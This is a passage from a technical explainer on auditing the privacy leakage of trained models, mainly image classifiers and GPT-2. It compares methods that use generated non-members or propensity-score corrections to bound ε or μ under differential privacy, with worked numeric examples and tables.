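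Kazmi and colleagues anticipated this problem and gave the baseline a comparable clue, the loss of a "helper" model that performs the same task as the audited one but trains on other data. The choice of helper greatly affects the result. The table gives the baseline's bound on c for CIFAR-10 with different helpers. It also gives the result that each would have produced for a ResNet101 image classifier trained for 100 epochs (passes over the data), for which the attack's bound on c + ε was 3.60.

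| Helper for the baseline | Bound on c | Reported leakage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained on ImageNet photographs | 1.12 | 2.48 |
| None | 1.25 | 2.35 |
| ResNet101 trained on real non-members | 2.01 | 1.59 |
| Wide ResNet trained on real non-members | 2.21 | 1.39 |
| Wide ResNet trained on generated images | 2.44 | 1.16 |

The audited model and the attack are the same in every row, yet the highest result is more than twice the lowest. Kazmi and colleagues used the last helper, which is the most cautious choice. They also state that the training algorithm does not satisfy DP at the reported value of ε if the baseline's bound on c is tight, but the auditor cannot check whether it is.

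### What PANORAMIA measured

Kazmi and colleagues compared the results with two audits that used real held-out records. One used PANORAMIA's type of attack. The other applied the one-run calculation to a simple loss attack, which is also scored on recognising non-members. The table gives averages over five runs with about 10,000 test records each, so some differences are off by 0.01.

| Audited model | Bound on c | Bound on c + ε | PANORAMIA | Real non-members | One-run calculation |
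| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet101, 20 epochs | 2.44 | 2.76 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| ResNet101, 50 epochs | 2.44 | 3.11 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| ResNet101, 100 epochs | 2.44 | 3.60 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| GPT-2, 37 epochs | 3.62 | 3.85 | 0.22 | 1.04 | 2.82 |
| GPT-2, 75 epochs | 3.62 | 5.20 | 1.57 | 2.52 | 4.71 |
| GPT-2, 150 epochs | 3.62 | 6.02 | 2.40 | 3.60 | 5.73 |

As expected, PANORAMIA measures more leakage in models trained for longer. For images, its estimates are also close to those from audits with real non-members. Since its estimates are lower in every row, Kazmi and colleagues conclude that the baseline was strong enough. That is reasonable for these models, because if a valid audit shows that ε is at least 1.22, then ε is also at least 1.16. But this check requires real non-members, and an auditor who has those does not need generated ones.

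For text, PANORAMIA misses much more leakage. At 37 epochs, the interval around its estimate (0.22 ± 0.37) includes zero, and Kazmi and colleagues claim no detection, although both comparison audits found clear leakage. They attribute this to the quality of the generated text and the weakness of the attack. At 150 epochs, the size of the test also limits the result. With about 5,000 members among the test records, even an attack that made no errors could only show that c + ε is at least about 6. Subtracting 3.62 for the generator leaves a maximum of about 2.4, which is what PANORAMIA reported. A poor generator therefore lowers the highest result the audit can report.

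An auditor can generate more non-members but cannot easily find more real non-members. With larger test sets, PANORAMIA's result for the 100-epoch ResNet101 rose to 2.62, while the one-run calculation, limited by the supply of held-out images, reached 2.23. Kazmi and colleagues count this as an advantage of the method. It may well be, but nothing shows that the part of a result above the best valid bound is leakage.

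The method failed on tabular data. Kazmi and colleagues audited small neural networks trained on Adult, a dataset of census records. PANORAMIA gave 0 ± 0.14 after 10 epochs and 0.06 ± 0.16 after 100, while the one-run calculation gave about 0.65 for both. Some people in Adult have extreme values, such as very large capital gains, which the generator rarely reproduced. The baseline could identify these records as real with near certainty, so its bound on c was high. Both bounds also depended on a handful of such records, and varied a lot depending on which ones were in the test set. Unusual records are often the most exposed to membership inference, so this is a serious limitation.

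Kazmi and colleagues also audited ResNet18 classifiers trained with DP-SGD.

| Proved limit on ε | PANORAMIA | One-run calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 15 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| none | 1.43 | 1.47 |

We can conclude little about these models from the zeros. At a proved limit of 1, the attack's bound on c + ε was 1.41, far below the baseline's 2.44 for c alone. The attack used the noisy private model's loss, while the baseline used the helper's, which was evidently a better clue to whether an image was generated. The attack's bound would have had to rise by more than 1 before PANORAMIA reported any leakage.

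The results also varied between models with the same guarantee. For two ResNet18 models with a proved limit of 15, PANORAMIA reported 1.13 and 0, and the one-run calculation found a similar gap. Kazmi and colleagues suspect that the audit responds more to overfitting than to the proved ε. For another private model, a Wide ResNet with a limit of 10, PANORAMIA reported 0.34 and the one-run calculation 0.17, so PANORAMIA's result is not always the lower of the two. Neither method detected any leakage from GPT-2 models trained with DP-SGD, with limits from 1 to 10.

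### The 2026 re-examination

Cebere and colleagues reproduced the CIFAR-10 experiment with StyleGAN2 images. Their baselines were the classifiers they use to estimate propensity scores, which take only features from an independent vision model as input. These classifiers easily separated real from generated images, with AUCs of about 0.915 to 0.975. Cebere and colleagues concluded that such images are unsuitable as matched non-members and built a better generator for their own audit.

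We can translate this result into PANORAMIA's terms. If a generator is c-close, no classifier can have an AUC above 1 − e^(−c)/2. The limit is 0.956 when c = 2.44, and an AUC of 0.975 requires a c of at least 3.0, ignoring sampling error. If the original images were as easy to recognise, the ResNet101 results would change as follows.

| Training | Reported with c ≥ 2.44 | With c ≥ 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
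| 20 epochs | 0.33 | 0 |
| 50 epochs | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 100 epochs | 1.16 | 0.60 |

Like the original results, the figures in the last column are not lower bounds. The true c could be higher than 3.0, and an attack using the new features might also do better than the original attack. Even so, the baseline seems to have missed a substantial part of the difference between the two sets, although Kazmi and colleagues tested it carefully, with several helpers and increasing amounts of training data. The audits with real held-out images show that the models did leak, but the generated images alone could not have established how much.

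For text, by contrast, Cebere and colleagues found enough overlap for a corrected audit. When they followed PANORAMIA's generation procedure for GPT-2, their classifiers reached AUCs of only 0.64 to 0.68. But PANORAMIA's original baseline, a GPT-2 classifier that read the text directly and also used a helper model's loss, had a bound of 3.62. This means it was right more than 97% of the time on the chunks it was most confident about.

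The two findings can both be true if a small share of the real chunks is very easy to recognise. The generators were also trained in separate runs, so they may have differed in quality. Still, the contrast is a good reason to run a classifier on the raw text as well as on an encoder's features.

### What a generator has to reproduce

Synthetic text can look realistic and still be easy to distinguish from real text. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, asked GPT-4 to paraphrase blog posts. A classifier based on word counts separated the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.76, and a small neural network reached 0.99. Words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" were much more common in the paraphrases. A generator trained on the author's own texts to complete passages worked better, but the researchers still needed to correct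 for the remaining difference.

Their correction adapts PANORAMIA's comparison to the simpler question of whether a model was trained on a given collection at all. They train one classifier on the text and another on the text plus membership scores from the model, then test whether the second does significantly better. This avoids estimating ε. However, the test still attributes any advantage of the second classifier to membership, so it can wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the collection if the text-only classifier is too weak.

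Generated records also need realistic labels. StyleGAN2's images had none, so Kazmi and colleagues labelled them with a classifier that was 80% accurate on real test images. An audited model may have a high loss on a mislabelled image just because the label is wrong, which makes the image look like a non-member even if the model has memorised nothing.

Links between records may be the hardest thing to reproduce. Cebere and colleagues give the example of the Enron emails, where the same names and addresses recur across messages and many emails belong to threads in which people quote and answer one another. A generator that writes each email separately can imitate a typical message without producing any threads.

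Generated emails that lack the links between real emails can distort the audit in two ways. First, a classifier trained on one email in a thread can recognise the others as real from their shared text, without using the model. Second, a real email left out of the model's training data may quote one that was included, so the model predicts part of it well. A generated email has no such link, so its loss is higher. The gap in loss between members and generated emails is then larger than the gap between members and real held-out emails, and the audit overstates leakage.

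Even with a random split of real documents, an audit can give a false result if it ignores similarities between passages from the same document. Zhao and colleagues randomly divided one blogger's posts into three sets and fine-tuned a model on the first. They then ran a standard test for whether the model had been trained on the second set, using the third for comparison. The test falsely indicated that it had, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Each post has its own subject and vocabulary, so passages from the same post resemble one another, but the test treated them as independent. A classifier that used only the text could barely tell the second and third sets apart, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59.

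Kazmi and colleagues partly guarded against dependence between the Wikipedia records by using at most 50 chunks from each article. The chunks from one article still share its subject, and the eight continuations of each prompt share a starting point. PANORAMIA's proof assumes that the records are independent, so its stated confidence is only approximate for data like this.

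## Correcting the privacy bound with propensity scores

A valid correction has to remove at least as much as the records' content could contribute to the guesses. Subtracting a baseline's result from an attack's result can remove too little, because the baseline gives only a lower bound on the shift between members and non-members. Cebere and colleagues instead use the propensity score π(x), a record's probability of membership given its content alone, to calculate how much the content could contribute. If π(x) is between 0.2 and 0.8 for every record, content alone never makes membership or non-membership more than four times as likely as the alternative, so any stronger evidence has to come from the model.

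There are two proposed corrections to the privacy bound. The global correction applies the largest shift in the audit set to every record, while the pointwise correction applies only each record's own shift. Both leave the attack's scores unchanged, unlike the score transport method in the next section. Both also assume equal numbers of members and non-members, with the members drawn independently from one distribution and the non-members drawn independently from another.

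### Charging every record for the largest shift

The global correction treats the choice of records as a privacy leak separate from the model's. Each audit record has a hidden bit, which is 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member. One mechanism draws a record for each bit, from the members' distribution if the bit is 1 and from the non-members' distribution if it is 0. A second mechanism trains the model on the records whose bit is 1. The auditor sees the records and the model and tries to recover the bits.

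Differential privacy has a composition rule for such combined releases. If one release is ε₁-DP and another is ε₂-DP, the two together are (ε₁ + ε₂)-DP, even if the second depends on the first. When every propensity is between η and 1 − η, the choice of records is ε_DS-DP with

ε_DS = ln((1 − η)/η).

If training is ε-DP, everything the auditor sees is therefore (ε + ε_DS)-DP. The auditor uses Steinke and colleagues' one-run calculation to get a lower bound on ε + ε_DS, then subtracts ε_DS. Flipping a bit adds a record to the training data or removes it, so the result is a bound for the add-or-remove definition of DP and doesn't need to be halved.

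Suppose an attack gets 898 of 1,000 guesses right and all propensities are between 0.2 and 0.8. The total bound is 2.0. Content can contribute at most ln 4, or about 1.39, so subtracting that amount gives a valid lower bound on ε of about 0.6.

Real data may contain a few records whose propensities fall outside the range. The approximate form of overlap allows for a share δ_DS of them, which the auditor adds to δ. This can greatly weaken the privacy bound, because the one-run theorem multiplies δ by the number of audit records. With 2,000 records and a δ_DS of 1%, the added term can account for up to 40 correct guesses on average. An attack that made 1,000 guesses and got every one right could not rule out ε = 0. The auditor can instead widen the range, which requires a larger correction to the bound, or drop the records outside it before the audit. Dropping records is safe if the rule for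 choosing them depends only on their content, because it does not change the propensities of the others.

### Two versions of the Gaussian rule

On the Gaussian scale, the same range of propensities gives a charge of

μ_DS = 2Φ⁻¹(1 − η),

which is 1.68 for η = 0.2. Cebere and colleagues state two rules for combining it with the model's μ. Their main text describes an audit that tests whether the total is (μ + μ_DS)-GDP. Their formal result and its proof in the appendix use √(μ² + μ_DS²) instead. The square root is the standard composition rule for Gaussian DP, and the appendix's first algorithm for this audit uses it too.

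The choice matters a lot. The table shows what an auditor would report after finding a total of at least 2.0 when every propensity is between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Rule | Lower bound on μ | Valid? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Square root, as in the proof | 1.08 | yes |
| Sum, as in the main text | 0.32 | yes, but needlessly low |
| No charge, as in the appendix's second algorithm | 2.00 | no |

The sum is at least as large as the square root, so using it can only lower the bound. The last row comes from pseudocode that tests the curve for μ and leaves out μ_DS. This looks like a mistake, but an auditor who copied it would apply no correction.

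The main text also moves δ_DS out of the trade-off curve and into the error probability, so that a 95% audit with a δ_DS of 1% would hold with 94% confidence. This cannot be right in general. In an audit set of 20,000 records, 1% is about 200 records. If the content of those records reveals their membership, an attack can restrict its guesses to 150 of them and be right every time. The audit would then almost always find leakage in a model that leaks nothing. The appendix's first algorithm avoids this problem by keeping δ_DS inside the curve.

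Even with the right formula, the global correction is very conservative. If the auditor keeps a few records with a propensity of 0.99, the correction is 4.6 on the ε scale for every record, including those whose content gives no clue about membership.

### Charging each record for its own shift

Bayes' rule separates the evidence about a single record into two parts:

ln [P(member | x, model) / P(non-member | x, model)] = ln [π(x) / (1 − π(x))] + ln [P(model | x in training) / P(model | x not in training)].

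The left side is the log-odds of membership after seeing both the record and the model. The first term on the right comes from the record's content. Its absolute value is the record's own shift, ε_DS(x), which is 0 for a propensity of 0.5, 1.39 for 0.8 or 0.2, and 4.6 for 0.99. The second term is the model's contribution, which is between −ε and ε if training is ε-DP.

The log-odds in favour of a correct guess are thus at most ε + ε_DS(x), so the guess is right with probability at most

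1 / (1 + e^(−ε − ε_DS(x))).

Without a shift, the limit would be 1/(1 + e^(−ε)), which is the usual e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The pointwise correction restores this limit by randomly discarding some guesses. The auditor keeps each guess with the retention probability

b(x) = (1 + e^(−ε − ε_DS(x))) / (1 + e^(−ε)).

Multiplying the two expressions gives 1/(1 + e^(−ε)) again. For ε = 1, a guess on a record with propensity 0.8 is right at most 92% of the time, and the auditor keeps 80% of such guesses. With propensity 0.99, the guess is right at most 99.6% of the time, and the auditor keeps 73%. In both cases, the chance that a guess is right and kept is at most 73%, as in an audit without a shift. The original binomial limit therefore still applies to the number of correct guesses kept, and the auditor can compute a lower bound on ε in the usual way.

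Cebere and colleagues call b(x) the "tampering parameter" and describe the procedure as randomised abstention. Discarded guesses have to stay in the total, r, and count as wrong. The word "abstention" could mislead an auditor into subtracting them, which would undo the correction, because keeping a guess on a record with propensity 0.99 doesn't change how likely that guess is to be right.

Since b(x) depends on the ε under test, the auditor should start at ε = 0, raise it in small steps, and stop at the first value the test fails to reject. This procedure keeps the bound valid.

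When δ is above 0, the limit on the probability of v or more kept correct guesses grows by

mδ(1 + e^(−ε)) · Σ P[W = v − i]/i, summed over i from 1 to v,

where m is the number of audit records and W is the binomial variable with r trials. With 2,000 records and δ = 10⁻⁵, the part before the sum is at most 0.04, and the whole term is usually negligible.

Causal studies reweight records more often than they discard guesses. A member with a propensity of 0.1 would count ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar records that are non-members. Cebere and colleagues use reweighting to prove a limit on an attack's error rates, but their proof assumes that the results for different records are independent, which is rarely true when all the scores come from one model. Discarding guesses works no matter how the scores depend on one another.

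### The stricter rule for a whole trade-off curve

To test a claim about μ or another trade-off curve, the auditor needs a rule that does not depend on a single ε. The f-DP version of the theorem uses

b(x) = e^(−ε_DS(x)),

which equals the smaller of π(x) and 1 − π(x) divided by the larger. It keeps every guess at a propensity of 0.5, a quarter of them at 0.8 and about 1% at 0.99.

Cebere and colleagues introduce this rule as the limit of the ε-DP rule when ε goes to infinity, but that limit is 1, which would mean no correction. The ε-DP formula approaches e^(−ε_DS(x)) as ε goes to minus infinity, so the statement may contain a sign error. A sign error there would not affect the rule, which the appendix proves directly.

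In the proof, q is the probability that the model's output is in an arbitrary set, and p′ is the probability that it is in the set and the guess on a given record is both correct and kept. Without a shift, a claimed curve f requires p′ ≤ 1 − f(q − p′). A shift can weaken this constraint by making wrong guesses up to e^(ε_DS(x)) times rarer. Because f is convex, keeping a share e^(−ε_DS(x)) of the guesses is enough to restore the inequality. The recursive calculation of Mahloujifar and colleagues then works as before.

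The f-DP rule is probably stricter than necessary. The claims ε = 0 and μ = 0 both mean that the model leaks nothing, but for this claim at a propensity of 0.8, the ε-DP rule keeps 62.5% of guesses and the f-DP rule keeps 25%. The appendix's algorithm for (ε, δ)-DP also uses the f-DP rule. This is valid because keeping fewer guesses never inflates the bound, but it loses much of the advantage of testing a specific ε.

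### Effective sample size

Suppose an audit set has 1,000 records with a propensity of 0.5, 500 with 0.8 and 500 with 0.99. Under the f-DP rule, the sum of the retention probabilities is

1,000 × 1 + 500 × 0.25 + 500 × 0.01 ≈ 1,130.

This is the effective sample size. The 500 records at 0.99 contribute about five to it.

The table compares the corrections for a hypothetical attack that identifies every record correctly. It gives lower bounds on ε at 95% confidence, with δ = 0.

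| Correction | Records guessed | Lower bound on ε |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (invalid) | all 2,000 | 6.5 |
| Global | all 2,000 | 1.9 |
| Pointwise, ε-DP rule | all 2,000 | about 5.4 |
| Pointwise, f-DP rule | all 2,000 | about 0.2 |
| Pointwise, f-DP rule | the 1,000 at propensity 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Pointwise, no discarded guesses | all 2,000 | 5.9 |

The last row uses another method from the appendix. The auditor keeps every guess and raises the benchmark instead, comparing the number of correct guesses with the number of heads from a set of biased coins, one per record, where each coin's chance of heads is its record's limit. For a perfect attack, the bound is then roughly the natural logarithm of 1,130/3. An audit without a shift follows the same formula with r in place of 1,130, so the effective sample size here is the r at which such an audit would give the same bound. For δ above 0, Cebere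 and colleagues prefer discarding guesses, because this method handles δ less well.

Under the f-DP rule, the effective sample size is a less reliable guide. The attack does far better on half of the records than on all of them, because each discarded guess counts as wrong. Even an algorithm that leaks nothing can get half of its guesses right, so a guess helps the auditor only if the chance that it is both right and kept is above one half. No guess can meet this condition if its record's propensity is above 2/3 or below 1/3, because the retention probability is then below one half. The auditor should therefore check how many records have propensities between 1/3 and 2/3, as well as the effective sample size.

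Cebere and colleagues suggest an attack that accounts for this. It ranks guesses by its confidence multiplied by the retention probability, and abstains on the lowest-ranked ones. It therefore ranks a fairly confident guess on a record with a propensity of 0.5 above a very confident guess on a record with a propensity of 0.9.

### Why only one kind of error is safe

Both corrections so far assume that the auditor knows the propensities. In practice, this is true when a random split or a random identifier determined membership. Otherwise, the auditor has to estimate them with a classifier. Cebere and colleagues show that both corrections remain valid if every estimate is at least as far from 0.5 as the true propensity. For example, if the true propensity is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.9, the bound is still valid, but it is lower than it could be because the auditor discards too many guesses.

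The opposite error can make the audit report leakage that does not exist. Suppose the model leaks nothing, and 1,000 records have a true propensity of 0.9, but the classifier gives them 0.8. An attack that ignores the model and always guesses "member" is right 900 times. Under the ε-DP rule, the auditor discards too few guesses and reports a lower bound on ε of about 0.45. With more records, the bound would approach 0.81, the difference between the true and estimated log-odds. The f-DP rule is strict enough to tolerate this error, but neither rule helps if the classifier misses the shift entirely and gives these records 0.5. The auditor then keeps all 900 correct guesses and reports a bound of about 2.0.

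### Allowing for sampling error in the propensities

A classifier trained on a limited number of records would have given somewhat different scores if the sample had been different. Cebere and colleagues estimate how much this affects the bound with a bootstrap, which imitates fresh samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one:

1. Draw members and non-members at random, with replacement, until there are as many of each as before. Some records appear several times and others not at all.
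2. Refit the whole propensity model on this sample, including the preprocessing and calibration.
3. Recompute the retention probabilities and the privacy bound. The audited model, the attack's scores and the membership labels stay the same.
4. Repeat this 600 times and report the 2.5% quantile of the bounds, which is about the 15th lowest.

Each bound has a 2.5% chance of error, and the bootstrap adds another 2.5%, for an intended confidence level of 95%. The bootstrap can also reveal instability that doesn't show up in a single fit. On CIFAR-10, one tree-based classifier had a calibration error below 2% when fitted once on the full data, but the error was considerably larger across the resamples.

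The 95% level is only approximate, however. It holds for large samples, under regularity conditions that Cebere and colleagues say nobody can verify in practice. Roughly, the conditions require the bound to change smoothly when the propensity function changes slightly. This is doubtful for small audits, because the bound depends on whole numbers of correct guesses and cannot fall below 0.

More importantly, the bootstrap measures only sampling error. If the encoder removes the clue that separates members from non-members, all 600 classifiers will miss it, so their agreement is not evidence that the bound is valid. Using several encoders and several types of classifier is a partial safeguard. The auditor can report the lowest of the resulting bounds without further correction, because it is valid as long as at least one of them is. Reporting the highest is the kind of selection that Dorseuil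 and colleagues warn about. Choosing among random draws of which guesses to discard would be the same kind of selection, so the auditor should fix the random seed in advance.

### How a sceptic can refute a propensity model

No one can prove that a propensity model is cautious enough, but a sceptic can show that it is not. Cebere and colleagues turn the audit on the propensity model itself. The sceptic

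1. takes the published propensity scores and calculates the retention probabilities for ε = 0;
2. builds a better classifier that uses only the records' content, trained on separate data;
3. uses it to guess membership in the audit set, without querying the audited model;
4. discards guesses at random according to the published model's retention probabilities, and counts the correct ones that remain.

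These guesses cannot reflect any leakage from the model, so ε is 0. If the published scores are cautious enough, each guess is both right and kept at most half the time. If the number of such guesses is too high to be due to chance, the scores are not cautious enough.

In the example with a true propensity of 0.9 and a published score of 0.8, the sceptic makes 1,000 guesses and gets about 900 right. Keeping 62.5% of guesses, as the published model implies, leaves about 562 correct ones, and 527 would be enough to reject the model at the 5% level. If the true propensity were 0.82, the expected count would be about 512, and the sceptic would need more than 4,000 such records for an even chance of detecting the error.

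The blind attack on LAION-MI captions could get 890 of 990 guesses right from rare characters alone. If an auditor had published propensity scores of 0.5 for those captions, the correction would not have removed any of the 890 correct guesses, though random guessing would get about 495 right.

A propensity model that passes such a test may still be wrong, because the sceptic may have missed the same clue as the auditor. Passing is stronger evidence if many capable people have tried to find a flaw. Cebere and colleagues therefore recommend releasing the propensity model, the audit records and the procedure with the result.

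### A test with a known answer

To check the corrections, Cebere and colleagues built an algorithm with a known μ. A coin flip decides whether each of its 20,000 possible records is a member. For each record, the algorithm publishes a number drawn from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, adding 1 if the record is a member. The true μ is therefore 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The attack uses each record's published number as its membership score.

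They then added a shift without changing the algorithm. At shift level λ, a randomly chosen fraction λ/4 of the records get an extra feature, which matches the record's membership with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λ)). At λ = 2, half the records have the feature, and it matches their membership 88% of the time. At λ = 4, all the records have it, and it matches 98% of the time. The published numbers are the same at every level, so any increase in the measured leakage is due to the shift.

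Without a shift, the corrected and uncorrected audits gave similar results, both below the true value. Cebere and colleagues attribute this gap to the inefficiency of one-run methods. Part of it presumably comes from the information that Agrawal and colleagues say an auditor loses by turning scores into yes-or-no guesses. As the shift grew, the uncorrected bound rose above 0.67 and became invalid, while both corrected bounds stayed below that value at every level of shift.

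The global correction quickly lost the ability to detect leakage. At λ = 2, it applies a μ_DS of 2.36 to every record, although half of them have no shift. An auditor would have to show a total above 2.36 before attributing any leakage to the model, and the model's true leakage raises the total only to 2.45. The pointwise correction keeps all guesses on the 10,000 records without the feature, so it remained informative at moderate shifts, but it also lost power at the strongest ones. At λ = 4, every record has a retention probability of about 2%, and no attack could show any leakage.

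This is good evidence that the formulas work when the propensities are easy to estimate. But the shift was in a single feature with a few possible values, and in real text or images the hard part is finding the features that matter.

### Four ways to train an image classifier

Cebere and colleagues next audited four versions of a Wide ResNet-50-2 image classifier, each trained for 100 epochs on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They used no data augmentation, weight decay or other regularisation, so memorisation was more likely.

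For non-members, they generated 104,000 images with a diffusion model and selected 50,000. They first removed 1,083 images that a group of independent classifiers confidently assigned to the wrong class. They then divided the real images of each class into 250 clusters and chose generated images to match the cluster sizes and the mix of easy and difficult images. A moderate distribution shift remained between the generated and real images.

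The table gives the corrected bounds after 100 epochs. Each range covers four propensity models.

| Training | Trainable parameters | Lower bound on μ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained network, new linear layer only | 20,490 | 0.029–0.083 |
| Pretrained network, new multi-layer head only | 16.8 million | 0.587–0.652 |
| Pretrained network, all layers | 66.9 million | 0.434–0.507 |
| All layers from scratch | 66.9 million | 0.576–0.622 |

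The choice of propensity model made little difference. The model with the fewest trainable parameters showed by far the least leakage. The bounds for all four models started near zero and rose during training. The rise is what memorisation would produce, since the records and the shift between members and non-members stayed the same throughout.

The differences among the other three models are less informative. Each version comes from a single training run, and a higher lower bound does not prove greater leakage, because the attack may simply have worked better on that model. The bounds are also low in absolute terms. Dong and colleagues would call an algorithm with a μ of 0.5 reasonably private, but the results do not show that the true μ is close to these bounds.

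Cebere and colleagues also audited the models with real held-out CIFAR-10 images, which need no correction. After the first few epochs, the bounds from real images were higher than the corrected ones and showed broadly the same pattern. The propensity models were not given the labels, so they could not correct for labelling errors in the generated images, but the comparison suggests that such errors did not inflate the corrected bounds, at least not enough to push them above those from real images. Audits that ignored the shift between real and generated images gave much higher bounds.

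### A language model at three stages of training

In their text experiment, Cebere and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 95,085 chunks of Wikipedia text for 200 epochs. They audited copies of the model saved at epochs 37, 75 and 150 of that run.

They generated the non-members as in PANORAMIA, with a separate GPT-2 model fine-tuned on 29,582 chunks, some of which were also in the audited model's training data. They kept 97,536 continuations from 12,678 prompts, and no continuation matched a real chunk exactly. The table gives the bounds on μ across six propensity models.

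| Epoch | Corrected bound | Uncorrected bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 37 | 0.172–0.211 | 0.725 |
| 75 | 0.498–0.577 | 1.399 |
| 150 | 0.670–0.758 | 1.856 |

At an FPR of 1%, a μ of 1.856 would allow an attack to identify 32% of members, while a μ of 0.67 would allow only 5%. An auditor who ignored the shift would report much more leakage from the final model. But the correction also discards genuine evidence of memorisation, so the gap between the columns does not measure how much of the apparent leakage was false.

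The privacy bound rises more over training than it varies between propensity models. The bounds at any one epoch differ by at most 0.088, while the lowest bound at each epoch rises by 0.326 and then by 0.172. The model's loss on held-out text also worsened at the later stages, a sign that it was overfitting. Earlier audits of GPT-2 models at the same three stages, with real held-out text as non-members, found a similar increase. The audit therefore probably detected real memorisation.

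The exact values are less certain. PANORAMIA's raw-text baseline identified some real chunks with near certainty, whereas the encoder-based propensity models found only a moderate shift, although the two used different generators. If the encoder loses the features that make those chunks recognisable, their estimated propensities are too close to 0.5, and an attack that guesses mainly on them could make the corrected bound too high. All six propensity models used the same encoder, so their agreement does not rule this out. A raw-text classifier could test it directly.

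## Estimating how matched non-members would have scored

The propensity corrections do not change the attack's scores, but discount guesses on records whose content already suggests whether they are members. An auditor can instead estimate the scores that matched non-members would have had, and compare the members' scores with those. The paper by Even and colleagues, which first appeared as *Membership Inference Attacks from Causal Principles*, gives more weight to non-members that resemble members, and estimates how well an attack works on average. Yang and colleagues predict the matched non-members' scores and use them to compute a lower bound on μ.

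### Causal versions of the usual measures

Let Y(1) and Y(0) be a record's potential scores with and without training on it. The causal membership advantage is the average effect of training on the score:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)], averaged over records from the members' distribution.

The auditor observes Y(1) for the known members but lacks the average Y(0) for records of the same kind. With matched non-members, the auditor could measure that average directly.

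The ROC curve also has a causal version. At each threshold, the causal TPR is the share of member-like records that would score above the threshold if the model trained on them, and the causal FPR is the share of the same records that would score above it if the model did not. The area under this curve is the causal AUC. Even and colleagues define it through the curve because the usual interpretation, the chance that a random member outscores a random non-member, is ambiguous when the same model scores both records. Swapping which of the two was in the training data would change both scores.

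### Weighting the non-members

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 members, 900 clean photographs and 100 noisy ones, and 1,000 non-members, 100 clean and 900 noisy. The model's average losses are as follows.

| Photographs | Members | Non-members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Noisy | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Training lowered the loss by 0.3 on both kinds of photograph. But the average loss is 0.28 for members and 1.22 for non-members. This gap of 0.94 is larger than 0.3 because most of the non-members are noisy.

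In this audit set, a clean photograph has a propensity π of 0.9 and a noisy one has 0.1. The auditor weights each non-member by its odds of membership, π/(1 − π), which is 9 for a clean photograph and 1/9 for a noisy one. The 100 clean non-members then count as 900 and the 900 noisy ones as 100, which matches the mix among the members. Their weighted average loss is 0.58, and the gap shrinks to the correct 0.30.

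Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. With n₁ members, the estimated advantage is

(1/n₁) · Σ Y over members − (1/n₁) · Σ [π(x)/(1 − π(x))] · Y over non-members.

One formula in the paper's appendix instead divides the second sum by the number of non-members, which is right only when the two sets are the same size.

The same weights correct the FPR. If 40 clean and 9 noisy non-members out of 1,000 score above some threshold, the raw FPR is 4.9%. The weighted FPR is (40 × 9 + 9 × 1/9)/1,000, or 36.1%, which estimates the share of matched non-members that the attack would wrongly flag.

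Weighting makes the estimate less precise. If scores vary equally among clean and noisy photographs, the weighted average of these 1,000 non-members is about as precise as a plain average of 123 matched ones. Precision falls quickly as the shift grows, because a non-member with a propensity of 0.99 counts 99 times and a few such records can determine the result.

This estimate needs only half of the overlap condition, which is that every kind of member also occurs among the non-members. If a kind is missing, there are no scores to reweight for it. Non-members unlike any member do no harm because they get weights near 0.

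### Predicting scores and combining the two methods

The auditor can also estimate the missing scores by regression. They fit a model m(x) that predicts a non-member's score from its features, apply it to every member, and subtract the average prediction from the members' average score. In the example, the model would predict a loss of 0.5 for clean photographs and 1.3 for noisy ones. Its average prediction for the members would be 0.58, as before.

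This avoids extreme weights, but a poor regression gives a wrong answer. The doubly robust estimator combines both methods by using the weights to correct the regression's errors:

(1/n₁) · Σ (Y − m(x)) over members − (1/n₁) · Σ [π(x)/(1 − π(x))] · (Y − m(x)) over non-members.

Suppose the regression ignores noise and predicts a loss of 1.22 for every photograph. Used alone, it would give the uncorrected gap of 0.94. But it overestimates the loss of the clean non-members by 0.72 and underestimates that of the noisy ones by 0.08. Weighting these errors by 9 and 1/9 lowers the predicted average from 1.22 to the correct 0.58. If the regression is right and the propensities are wrong, the errors average zero for each kind of photograph, so the weights hardly matter.

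The estimator therefore needs only one of the two models to be right. If both fail to account for noise, the estimator returns 0.94 again. This is a real risk when an auditor gives both models features from the same encoder, because any clue the encoder loses is missing from both.

To correct a whole ROC curve by regression, the auditor must predict the probability that a non-member's score exceeds each threshold. The auditor can do this by fitting a separate classifier for each threshold or by modelling the full distribution of scores.

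### What the estimates assume about training

The estimates are reliable only if there is little interference between records that share a model. Even and colleagues state two conditions for the loss attack:

- replacing one training record changes the model's average loss on new records by at most α;
- replacing one training record changes the loss on any other training record by at most β.

With n audit records, the error in an audit with randomised membership is then of the order of

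1/√n + α√n + β√n.

The first term is ordinary sampling error. The other two grow with the number of audit records, so α and β must be much smaller than 1/√n. For regularised convex problems, such as ridge regression, α is roughly one over the size of the training set. With 10,000 audit records and a million training records, α√n is about 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for the sampling error. Neural networks have no such general guarantee, although earlier theory gives a similar rate for stochastic gradient descent with early stopping and a smooth loss. A network that fits its training data perfectly has a β of 0, because its loss on every training record is 0 whatever the other records are.

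In an observational audit, the error also includes the average mistake in the estimated odds, and the sampling error grows as the members' propensities approach 1. The theorem also assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the auditor estimated the propensities on separate data. An auditor with only one trained model can meet both of these conditions but can't measure α or β, because that would require retraining.

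### How well the weighting works

Even and colleagues tested the weighting in four settings where they also had matched non-members. The table gives the AUC of a loss attack.

| Audited model | Matched non-members | Shifted, uncorrected | Shifted, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge regression, simulated data | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Linear regression with DP-SGD, simulated data | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
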